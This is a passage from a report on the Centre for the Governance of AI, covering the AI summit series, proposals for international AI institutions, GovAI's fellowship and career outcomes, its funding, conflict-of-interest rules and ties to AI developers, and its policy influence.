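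In *The AI Summit Series*, a post on GovAI's blog, Velasco argued that the summits needed a niche because so many other forums already discussed AI. She wanted them to concentrate on advanced AI, include companies and civil society, and stay close to the work of governments' AI safety institutes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo, argued for keeping that focus. Its 30 authors included Garfinkel, Bengio and the Chinese scholar Xue Lan.

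The Paris summit, held a week after the memo, instead shifted its focus from safety to adoption, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain did not support its final statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described deep divisions in international governance, while eTrade for all considered the summit a success because it gave more room to innovation and the public good. In February 2026 the summit series moved to New Delhi, its first host in the Global South, where Indian officials expected 250,000 visitors to the conference and its exhibition. Chatham House predicted that a gathering with so many agendas would not produce a meaningful agreement on governance.

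The wider agenda makes sense because poorer countries have little reason to attend a meeting only about the risks of models that other countries build. But the most concrete results came from the first two summits, when the subject was narrow and the group small. Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, thinks the series has passed its peak and should become a place where countries compare their national AI strategies. Geneva is due to host the next summit in 2027.

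### Objections to an international regime

Much of the debate has been about whether AI resembles nuclear technology. OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA in May 2023, and Trager and colleagues explained why they preferred another model. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks the claims of states that do not have nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would be most useful in the strongest states, which are the least likely to let them in. Suspected treaty violations go to the UN Security Council, where politics can delay a response. Governments created nuclear technology and kept control of it, while private companies and universities lead AI development. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, but a thief can copy a trained model like any other file.

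Supporters of the analogy reply that training still takes large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how control of compute could support each of several regimes, including an agency like the IAEA and a non-proliferation treaty. One aim is to assure governments that nobody is secretly doing an unsafe training run. However, training keeps getting cheaper, so counting chips can help supervise the newest models but cannot prevent older capabilities from becoming widespread.

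Great powers may refuse even indirect inspection. Trager and colleagues conceded that the five permanent members of the Security Council have more in common on nuclear weapons and aviation than on AI. Their main answer is that each state's own regulator, rather than foreign officials, would see its companies' secrets. This helps, but setting standards can also require disclosing secrets. If an American company found a way to train models ten times more efficiently, the compute threshold ought to fall, and explaining why could alert Chinese competitors to the discovery.

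The IAEA dealt with a similar problem when it began to consider material from national intelligence services, after the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. It limited access to a few staff and punished leaks. The IAIO could do the same, or accept a recommended standard without hearing the technical reasons for it. Trager and colleagues expected such measures to reduce the problem but not fully solve it.

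Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that better design cannot overcome these obstacles, because national interests, political incentives and timing make it nearly impossible to agree on meaningful rules in advance. He wants researchers to work instead on how countries should react once AI has begun to transform the world. The record since 2023 mostly supports him on binding rules, as states have agreed to none at the global level. But reacting well also takes preparation, because officials who have never met and who measure AI's abilities in different ways will struggle to agree during a crisis.

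Readers may also be suspicious of the companies' role in these designs. Google DeepMind presented the four models on its blog in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), and Microsoft employees helped write the certification proposal. Common standards would save such companies money, and the Collaborative might become one of their large customers. Most of the designs also leave frontier development to private companies.

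Ho and colleagues did, however, disclose their affiliations and openly discuss the weaknesses of all four models. The certification scheme would also impose licences that many companies dislike. Their company ties are a better reason to look for options they left out, such as an agreed limit on development, than to dismiss the ones they described.

### What exists in late 2026

Work on building expert consensus has advanced furthest, and two bodies are doing it. The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley Park summit, and the British government provides its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists China among them but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies. They control the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line. Their control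 makes the report quicker to write but commits governments to less.

The UN's scientific panel has 40 researchers and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. The panel is meant to supply evidence, which the Dialogue is meant to turn into direction for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier, partly to complement the panel's assessment. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants the Dialogue to connect these efforts. She runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society together, and helped lead a session of the Dialogue. She compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

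Government institutes that test AI models have their own group, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It could supply the missing safety tests, but it cannot require states or companies to use them.

After the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, the American government also announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel is for reacting to accidents, which is close to what Leicht recommended.

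The table compares these bodies with the four functions from 2023.

| Body | Expert consensus | Standards and monitoring | Wider access | Joint safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | Reviews research |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | Reviews research |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discusses the evidence | Discussion only | Discussion only | No |
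| Network of institutes | Partly, on how to test models | Shared testing methods, no monitoring | No | Some cooperation, no shared laboratory |
| US-China channel | No | Information about incidents | No | No |

None of the five buys AI for poorer countries as Gavi buys vaccines, and none runs a laboratory like CERN. Money is one obstacle to a joint laboratory, but access to models may be a larger one. Anthropic has turned down Britain's institute once, and an international project would have even less influence over an American company.

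No one certifies states either. The nearest equivalent to the trade bans is the EU's AI Act, because foreign developers must meet its requirements to sell general-purpose models in Europe. The Act applies directly to companies, so their governments do not have to agree to it. Its reach depends on how much a developer wants European customers, and a government that trains models for its own use does not need them.

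## The fellowship and where its fellows go

Any national or international agency that tests models or inspects data centres needs people who understand AI. GovAI trains some of them, mainly through a three-month fellowship in London and Washington. It also offers one-year posts, placements in government and a part-time course.

### From application to project

GovAI selected its summer 2026 London cohort in four stages, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. Applicants submitted a written application, and those who passed took an automated assessment of about 20 minutes. GovAI then paid the remaining candidates to do a work test at home and interviewed the finalists. The process ran until March for a fellowship starting in June.

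GovAI looks for applicants who write clearly and even-handedly, have relevant knowledge, are open to feedback and have a sense of which research questions are worth pursuing. They should also be seriously interested in a career in AI governance. GovAI does not require a degree but expects most strong candidates to have done graduate study, research or policy work. Fellows received £12,000, about £1,000 a week, plus help with travel costs.

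Each fellow meets weekly with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network. The fellow spends two weeks exploring the field, then chooses a project with the supervisor's advice. The result may be a report, a journal article or a blog post. Iyngkarran Kumar's forecast of how many models would pass each compute threshold came out of a fellowship. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat, studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

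Fellows also attend seminars, question invited experts and comment on one another's unfinished work. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next jobs with its staff. Alumni surveyed in 2024 said the contacts they had made had helped their later careers a great deal, and GovAI began holding events to keep former fellows in touch.

In 2026 GovAI added an "applied" track for people who want to work in operations, communications, fundraising or management. GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects. GovAI lists Britain's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among the partners.

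### Longer posts and a shorter course

Research Scholars spend a year at GovAI and have more freedom than fellows. They can do research, advise officials or start a project of their own. GovAI had 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and hoped to support 18 to 20 in 2026.

Some scholars go on secondment, working temporarily in another organisation, either part-time or full-time. GovAI has sent people to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, where two supported the unit that studies long-term trends. Scholars learn how officials make decisions, which is hard to learn from outside, and the host gets a specialist it might struggle to recruit.

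The policy course suits people who want to keep their jobs while they study. GovAI first tried it in 2023 as a 12-week remote programme, and 16 people completed an improved version in 2025. Ninety per cent of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. The later American version is free and takes five hours a week, three of them for reading. Its participants get a grounding in the subject but do not carry out a three-month research project as fellows do.

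### Applications and places

Applications to the fellowship have risen much faster than the number of places.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 (or 74) | 0.45 (or 0.41) |

The figure of 24 comes from GovAI's statement that the next year's 36 fellows were a 50 per cent increase. For 2025, GovAI gives 81 fellows in its account of the programme but 74 in the director's note to the same report, and does not explain the difference. Its growth figures are consistent with 81.

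The last column is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances. People may apply more than once, and many who apply in one year would start in the next. Comparing the applications of 2024 with the 81 fellows of 2025 gives 0.84 fellows per 100 applications. By either method, fewer than one application in 100 has led to a place since 2024.

GovAI sees the rise as a sign of growing interest, and says that more people now apply in mid or late career. That is probably right, but language models have also made applications easier to write, so the number of serious candidates may have grown less than the number of applications.

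GovAI planned for about 100 fellows in 2026 and publishes actual numbers after each year ends. Part of the growth is in Washington. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* advertised a second cohort there, with an emphasis on bipartisan work and how American politics affects AI policy. Washington cohorts now have about 20 people and run twice a year, as the London ones do.

### Jobs after the fellowship

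About 60 per cent of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, according to GovAI. Most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. GovAI did not publish how many people this figure is based on. The figure cannot yet include most of the 2025 fellows, so it mainly describes earlier, smaller cohorts. If it held for the 36 fellows of 2024, about 22 of them would have such jobs.

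GovAI names some of the places where fellows and scholars have gone, but does not say how many went to each.

| Kind of employer | Fellows of 2024 | Fellows of 2025 | Research Scholars who left in 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office, UK AI Security Institute |
| Think tanks and nonprofits | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law and AI, Safe AI Forum | Demos, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
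| Companies and industry bodies | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind, Microsoft |

The best outside evidence is Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI. Clay found that roughly 80 per cent of the whole group still worked in AI safety, though he judged this quickly and partly with AI tools. He thinks his data cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profiles.

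Clay's figure is compatible with GovAI's lower one because he counted AI safety broadly, while GovAI counted only longer-term jobs in governance. He also found that 12 of the 118 people from GovAI went on to another fellowship, which helps explain why some alumni are in temporary posts a year later.

### Some careers

Jade Leung has had the most prominent government career of anyone from GovAI's early team, but she was a co-founder, not a fellow. She was head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud, and worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News (*UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*). She then joined Britain's AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer and led its testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

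In August 2025 Keir Starmer made her his AI adviser as well. She reported directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She held both posts until September 2026 and is now the institute's vice-chair. Leung had won a Rhodes Scholarship before she joined the Oxford group, so it is hard to know how much the group contributed to her later success.

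Claire Dennis, who led the 2024 paper on which areas of AI policy need international rules, was a fellow at ERA, another programme for newcomers to the field, and then a Research Scholar at GovAI. She now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA presents her as one of its successes, and GovAI lists Microsoft among its scholars' destinations. Both programmes may have helped her, but adding their results together would count her twice.

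Duff spent a decade in the Foreign Office, including a period as vice consul in Hong Kong, before his GovAI fellowship. He then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. John Halstead stayed at GovAI after his year as a Research Scholar and now leads its threat modelling team. Baobao Zhang, who ran many of the early surveys, became a professor. Other alumni have founded organisations, including Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests and training environments for AI companies.

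### Is the expertise scarce?

The main argument for the fellowship is the shortage of expertise that Garfinkel describes in his annual reports. If the fellowship gets someone into a ministry a year sooner, she could help write a rule that would otherwise have been written without her. Even if only 60 per cent of the 81 fellows of 2025 stay in the field, that is nearly 50 people, more than GovAI's full-time staff.

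The field may have enough new researchers, though. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed its staffing needs, thinks it lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can give out grants. She estimates that AI safety research programmes will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, of whom GovAI's 100 would be 4 to 5 per cent. The EA Forum post *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* makes a similar complaint about training programmes in general.

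GovAI partly agrees. When it introduced the applied track, it listed operations and communications staff, research managers and policy engagement professionals among the people most in demand. But the case for training researchers is stronger for government than for think tanks, because few officials have studied AI policy, and a surplus of applicants to research institutes does not fill government jobs.

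### Outlook and employers

Some critics worry that the fellowship narrows the range of opinion in the field. Applicants need an interest in AI governance, and fellows' supervisors come from GovAI and its network. Clay found 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos, a European programme. If the same few programmes train most newcomers, officials in different countries may end up with the same teachers and assumptions.

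However, only 15 of Clay's 118 GovAI alumni listed an earlier AI safety fellowship, so most seem to have come from outside this circle. Clay warns that people often leave junior programmes off their profiles, so 15 is a minimum. Neither count measures opinions. Surveying fellows about AI risk and regulation before and after their three months would show whether their views converge. Surveying rejected finalists at the same times would show whether this also happens to people who follow the subject without the fellowship.

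The fellowship also trains people whom AI companies then hire. This is deliberate, since GovAI advises industry as well as government. Hiring people who understand its risks may help a company manage them, but it may also help the company argue with regulators. Which effect is larger depends on how many fellows go into industry and how many into government, and on what they do there. GovAI publishes neither the numbers nor the roles.

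Clay roughly estimated that about 30 people across the nine programmes, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. This suggests that few fellows leave to do ordinary work on AI products, but the estimate excludes the companies' safety teams, and Clay did not give a separate figure for GovAI. A further question is whether the prospect of jobs at these companies makes researchers less critical of them.

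### What the survey cannot show

In the 2024 survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50 per cent. GovAI did not publish a response rate, and people who got good jobs are probably more willing to answer. Respondents also had to guess how their careers would have gone without the fellowship. Someone who already planned to work on AI policy may credit the programme with a job she would have found anyway.

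The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. One extra year in a 30-year career adds about 3 per cent, far less than 50 per cent. Respondents must have thought that the fellowship led them to much better jobs, or that work on AI in the next few years matters far more than later work. A few very high answers may also have raised the average.

Other programmes have the same problem. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 of them, not including GovAI, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. At MATS, which trains technical safety researchers, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. Thomas-Walters suspects that such people would have entered the field anyway, in which case the programme's results mostly reflect its ability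 to choose them.

The more selective a programme is, the harder it is to tell how much its teaching contributes to its fellows' success. If GovAI accepts one applicant in 200, and many of those it accepts already have long careers, a high share will do well whatever they learn in three months. Its placement rate could therefore rise just because its applicants improved.

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get strong people into the field faster, and that participants would presumably have taken a better offer if they had one. This fairly answers the charge that the programme is useless. GovAI could make the same argument, since anyone with a good permanent job in AI policy is unlikely to leave it for £12,000 over three months. But a fellow without a job offer in June might still have found one by the following spring without the fellowship.

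### Comparing fellows with rejected finalists

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. Selectors cannot tell precisely who will do well, so the two groups should be about equally able. If many more of the fellows work in the field 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Researchers could find most of this information on public profiles without a survey.

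One cohort would be too small for a reliable comparison. Suppose GovAI compared 30 fellows who only just got in with 30 finalists who only just missed out, and found that 60 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the finalists worked in AI governance. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 25 points, so the gap could be due to chance. With 120 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 12 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap. GovAI would need several years of cohorts to reach that number, or it could pool its data with other programmes, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

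GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, which it plans to use to improve selection and career support. To add rejected finalists, it would need their consent or another legal basis, because they gave their details only to apply for a place. Unlike a randomised trial, adding them would not require turning away better candidates. Kidd objected to a trial partly for that reason, since he expects very powerful AI within a few years and thinks every cohort matters.

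Even a good comparison with rejected finalists would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off. The strongest fellows may gain less because they need less help. Some rejected finalists would join another programme, so the comparison would measure GovAI's advantage over the next best option, which is still the more useful figure for a funder choosing between programmes.

Thomas-Walters also points out that a job counts as a gain for the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired somebody equally good. Comparing applicants cannot test this. If a fellow beats a rejected finalist to a post at the AI Security Institute, the fellowship has helped the fellow and would look successful in the data, but the institute may be no better off. To find out, someone would have to ask the institute who else it could have hired.

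## Closeness to developers and funders

Some former GovAI fellows take jobs at AI companies, and the institute has other links to the industry. Its founder has worked for Google DeepMind since 2021, AI company employees have co-written several of its best-known papers, and some of its main donors have ties to investors in Anthropic. GovAI has adopted rules to protect its independence, and critics have questioned since 2021 whether such rules are enough.

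### Posts on both sides

When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, Allan Dafoe was both its president and the head of a strategy and governance team at DeepMind. He also chaired GovAI's advisory board, according to the conflict-of-interest policy on GovAI's website, and stayed on the board until 2024.

Two of the other four advisers, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outside directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest donor. Toby Ord held no post at a developer or donor, but he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money.

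While planning its move out of Oxford, GovAI said it wanted a board on which none of industry, policy or academia had a majority. Judged by their main jobs alone, the five advisers met this aim. But three of them held positions at DeepMind or OpenAI, so a rule about main jobs did little to keep developers at a distance.

These ties have since loosened. In November 2023 Toner and McCauley voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and they left its board after he returned a few days later. Dafoe and Cotra left GovAI's board the following year. GovAI's report on 2025 lists five directors, none with a job at a developer or a donor. Three of them, Ord, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are university researchers, so the board now has the academic majority that GovAI once hoped to avoid.

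### Joint papers and private advice

Employees of AI developers helped write much of GovAI's early policy work. For five papers, the table counts authors by the employers they listed.

| Paper | Authors | At AI developers | At GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) | 21 | At least 12 | 2 |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) | 11 | 4 | 1 |
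| *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) | 19 | 5 | 4 |

Developers' staff account for at least 31 of the 87 names on the five papers and GovAI's for 13, although a few people appear more than once. All five propose policies for governments or for the whole industry. GovAI's researchers have more often worked without developers' staff when judging what companies do. Five people from GovAI wrote the 2025 paper on clauses that let a company relax its safeguards to match a rival, and three wrote the one on regulating companies that modify other companies' models.

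The economic research is a partial exception. Sam Manning estimated how much company work language models could affect with co-authors including Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin, who worked at OpenAI when they produced the ratings behind the estimate. OpenAI sells language models, so it benefits if people believe the models can help with a great deal of work, though readers can check the published method.

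GovAI gave several developers feedback on their safety frameworks in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2025 it also reported more requests for help from companies writing such policies. It did not name the companies or publish the feedback, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies followed the advice or whether GovAI was blunter in private than in public.

Some of the exchange took place in the open. In November 2024 GovAI and Britain's AI Security Institute held a conference on safety frameworks, where about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society discussed 51 papers.

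Over the same period Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. GovAI was advising companies while one of its leaders helped to write guidance for them. This overlap may have made the guidance more practical. It would be a problem if a company learned the drafters' plans through GovAI, or if GovAI became reluctant to criticise the code because Anderljung had worked on it. Neither annual report describes how GovAI kept the two roles apart.

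### Where the money comes from

When it relaunched, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds for their funding. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. About four fifths of the listed money therefore came from Open Philanthropy.

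Open Philanthropy has remained GovAI's largest known donor. Its list of grants has ten awards to GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling $13.0 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) adds $2.8 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. The June notice mentions support from May 2025 that does not appear on the list, so the true total is probably above $15.8 million.

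GovAI does not publish each donor's share of its funding, but its conflict-of-interest policy says that most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's grants dated 2024 total $3.5 million, equal to 58 per cent of GovAI's spending that year, and its known 2025 grants total $6.2 million, equal to 52 per cent of GovAI's spending in 2025.

These are rough estimates because grants and spending don't follow the same calendar. According to Open Philanthropy, one early grant of $2.5 million covered two years. Good Ventures updated the amount of the 2023 grant in July 2024. Still, if Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) stopped its support, GovAI would probably have to replace about half its budget or make deep cuts.

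The other donors in 2024 included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors. GovAI acknowledged that year that it relied on relatively few donors and wanted to find more. In 2025 it named the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview as donors, along with many who gave through two donation websites.

About four fifths of Open Philanthropy's money was for general support, so GovAI could decide how to use it. Open Philanthropy still has influence, because it files every grant on its list under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and an institute that needs another grant every year or so has a reason to keep working on those risks.

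One of the smaller grants paid about $50,000 for a workshop on compute strategy, apparently in 2022, before compute became one of GovAI's main subjects. The donor may have encouraged GovAI's interest in compute, or GovAI may have asked for money for a subject it had already chosen.

### The rules on conflicts of interest

Under GovAI's policy, staff and affiliates must withdraw from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, they also must not share their opinions on the decision. If GovAI had wanted to publish a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behave, an example its staff gave in 2021, Dafoe would have had to stay out of the decision and probably could not have commented on a draft.

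The policy does not define the two levels of conflict or specify who decides which applies. It also does not require GovAI to publish a record of who withdrew from what, so outsiders cannot check how often the rule has been applied.

GovAI accepts no donations from for-profit organisations, and none that it believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. This is stricter than the Partnership on AI's policy. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership started with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, and it still takes company money. It treats the main corporate gifts as general support so that companies do not gain undue influence over its agenda.

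GovAI's rule on donations applies to organisations, so a person who became rich from shares in an AI company could donate. It does not mention fees for advice. GovAI has never named a company among its donors, but outsiders cannot check who the anonymous donors of 2024 were or how they made their money.

GovAI has also let the policy go out of date. In May 2026 the version on its website still described Effective Ventures as its sponsor and Dafoe as the chair of its advisers, although both arrangements had ended in 2024. Readers could not learn from it which rules apply to the present board, but this does not prove that staff ignore the rules.

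### A question on a forum

The best early statement of the critics' case is a 2021 comment on GovAI's announcement that it was leaving Oxford. Dafoe was then due to co-lead the new organisation while working at DeepMind. The commenter pointed out that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price could be affected by rules on AI, and argued that a co-leader employed by DeepMind would therefore have a severe conflict of interest in anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation. The commenter also quoted questions from Dafoe's 2018 agenda about how a state might take control of AI companies, and asked what would happen to that part of the research.

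GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It described its earlier policy work as cautious and said the work had rarely taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. The staff had not yet settled their rules, but they expected to have a mixed board, at least one other leader and a practice of withdrawing from decisions. They also expected most of GovAI's collaborators to work for other employers, without its close supervision.

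This answered only part of the question, because the commenter had asked about what GovAI might avoid. Someone can withdraw from a decision about whether to publish a critical paper, but that doesn't help when nobody proposes the paper because everyone knows it would be awkward.

The original comment wrongly said that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, and in January 2022 the commenter withdrew this as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The commenter then looked for evidence of weaker pressure, and found that Alphabet's guidelines required senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its stock. This does not show how much Dafoe owned, but the argument does not depend on that, because people usually want their employer to do well, whatever the law requires.

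By the relaunch, Dafoe was no longer going to co-lead GovAI, and GovAI invited the commenter to respond to its new policy. The commenter praised it for naming its funders and suggested a permanent ban on company money, because even the hope of a future donation could affect an institute's judgment. The policy still says only that GovAI does not "currently" accept such donations. The commenter also asked whether the original wording, "private companies", included companies listed on a stock exchange. The policy now says "for-profit organisations", which includes them.

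The commenter also suggested that GovAI should take money from outside the effective altruism movement only if every board member agreed. This treats donors from the movement as safe, though many of GovAI's later critics think those donors are the problem.

### Donors with ties to AI companies

Anthropic raised its first round of investment in May 2021, five months before GovAI's relaunch. The round was led by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and is the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. Moskovitz and the Centre for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Two of the three funders that GovAI thanked at its relaunch therefore had a direct or close connection to an investor in Anthropic.

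Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy.

Critics can argue that donors influence research without giving orders, because researchers know what interests their donors and need the next grant. A donor who has invested in Anthropic may sincerely believe that the world is better off with a careful company among the leaders, and may prefer institutes that share this belief. Studies of how such a company should behave will then be easier to fund than studies of whether it should exist. If most institutes in a field depend on the same few donors, the second kind of study may never be written, and nobody will notice that it is missing.

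Open Philanthropy supported FHI from 2017 and GovAI from 2020, before Anthropic existed, which counts against the simpler charge that people funded GovAI to protect an investment. Its concern about AI came first, and the investments in Anthropic probably came from the same concern. GovAI's researchers have also criticised Anthropic by name. But a donor can start with good motives and still end up with a stake in the outcome. Some of GovAI's donors can now give more because Anthropic's rising value has left its early investors with more money to give away.

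### The case for staying close

GovAI's defence of its closeness to developers starts from the fact that they make the decisions. Developers still choose most of their own safety measures, so anyone who wants better practice this year has to persuade the people who run the tests. Companies are also affected by the shortage of expertise that Garfinkel describes, according to GovAI's report on 2023.

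Developers know things outsiders don't, such as what an unreleased model can do and which safeguards staff find unworkable. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring only because the company let one of METR's employees in. An institute that refused to talk to companies would have to rely on what they chose to publish.

This is a good argument for access, but METR's visit led to public findings, while GovAI's private feedback has not. There is also little evidence that private advice changes companies. Google DeepMind removed the broadest wording from its clause on competitors in September 2025, before GovAI published its criticism of such clauses. Private advice may have contributed, or the company may have acted on its own.

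Companies can also withdraw access. In September 2026, Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model, which showed that even a government body cannot count on access. An adviser who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to soften criticism.

OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 supports both sides. Toner and McCauley had far more access and formal power than any outside adviser, and they used that power to remove the chief executive, so a board seat had not made them deferential. But he was reinstated within a week, which suggests that advisers without a vote should not expect too much influence from their access.

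### Whose side the positions favour

If closeness to developers had biased GovAI, its researchers would tend to agree with the companies when money is at stake. The table compares the researchers' positions with the companies' on six subjects.

| Subject | GovAI researchers' position | Companies' position or interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier AI (2023) | Possibly necessary for the riskiest work | Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency two months earlier | Close |
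| Open release of models (2023) | Some future models may be too dangerous to publish at first | Suits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta | Close to some |
| Modified models (2025) | Any binding rules should start with the original developer | Adds to large developers' duties | Apart |
| Matching a rival's weaker safeguards (2025) | Mostly unconvincing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI allow for it | Apart |
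| Outside checks (2025–26) | Compliance reviews, supervisors and resident assessors | Private-sector experts were cooler about reporting to a public body, but two companies have promised to host assessors | Apart, then closer |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause (2026) | Disappointing but defensible | Anthropic's own decision | Partly close |

GovAI's researchers do not simply take the companies' side. Their views were closest to those of the leading developers in 2023, on two policies that would burden large companies with closed models less than their rivals. Critics of regulatory capture would predict this agreement. However, people who fear that criminals will misuse powerful models would reach the same conclusions without help from OpenAI, and some experts with no company ties did reach them.

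Company co-authors do not seem to have weakened the proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had eight authors from developers, discussed licences in detail. *From Principles to Rules*, which five people from GovAI's team wrote a year later, recommended starting mostly with broad principles. Strictness is a poor measure of independence, though, because a strict rule can help a large company if it hurts smaller ones more. Principles also leave much of the detail to the developers.

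GovAI's researchers have publicly criticised companies, but mainly their documents and procedures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Anderljung co-wrote, calls for a reliable way for outsiders to report flaws in AI models to the people who can fix them. In 2024 GovAI also designed a method for grading safety frameworks, but none of the 36 items it listed for 2025 is a set of grades. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, grades companies by name.

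None of the 36 titles on the same list mentions competition law, lobbying, copyright or a pause in AI development, all subjects that could embarrass developers. Titles don't show everything a paper covers, however, and the report on British regulation does recommend new copyright law. GovAI also addresses the subject of companies' money. In 2025 Manning and Saffron Huang wrote an article on how to share the wealth that AI may create, which continues the idea behind the windfall clause.

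The gaps could have other causes, including the donors' interests and the skills of the staff. Fear of offending companies cannot fully explain the lack of work on slowing development, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have now called for a slower pace. It better explains the lack of work on lobbying, because no company wants its lobbying studied.

GovAI's choice of guests follows a similar pattern. In November 2025, it named seven speakers and panellists for an event marking two years since the Bletchley Park summit. Three worked at AI companies, three were current or former British government members or advisers, and one studied AI at Stanford. None came from a group that campaigns against AI companies or for people whom AI has harmed.

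The most pointed criticism of named developers came after Dafoe left the board in 2024. His departure may have made such criticism easier, but there had also been less to criticise before. Anthropic broadened its clause on competitors only in October 2024, so the 2025 paper on such clauses could not have appeared much sooner.

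## Where its work shows in policy

In GovAI's report on 2024, Ben Garfinkel wrote that the first International AI Safety Report, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and companies' safety frameworks had all drawn on the institute's research and expertise. Institutes often make such claims, and officials seldom explain where an idea came from. The public record is enough to check some of these claims, but the evidence varies widely in strength.

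Evidence that GovAI influenced a policy is strongest when one of its researchers wrote an official text or held a formal role in producing it. A citation in an official document shows that somebody knew the work, but it is weaker evidence because officials sometimes add references to support a decision they have already made. A resemblance between a policy and an earlier GovAI paper is the weakest evidence, because the officials and the researchers may have taken part in the same discussions, or a company or another institute may have proposed the same thing.

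### The EU code of practice

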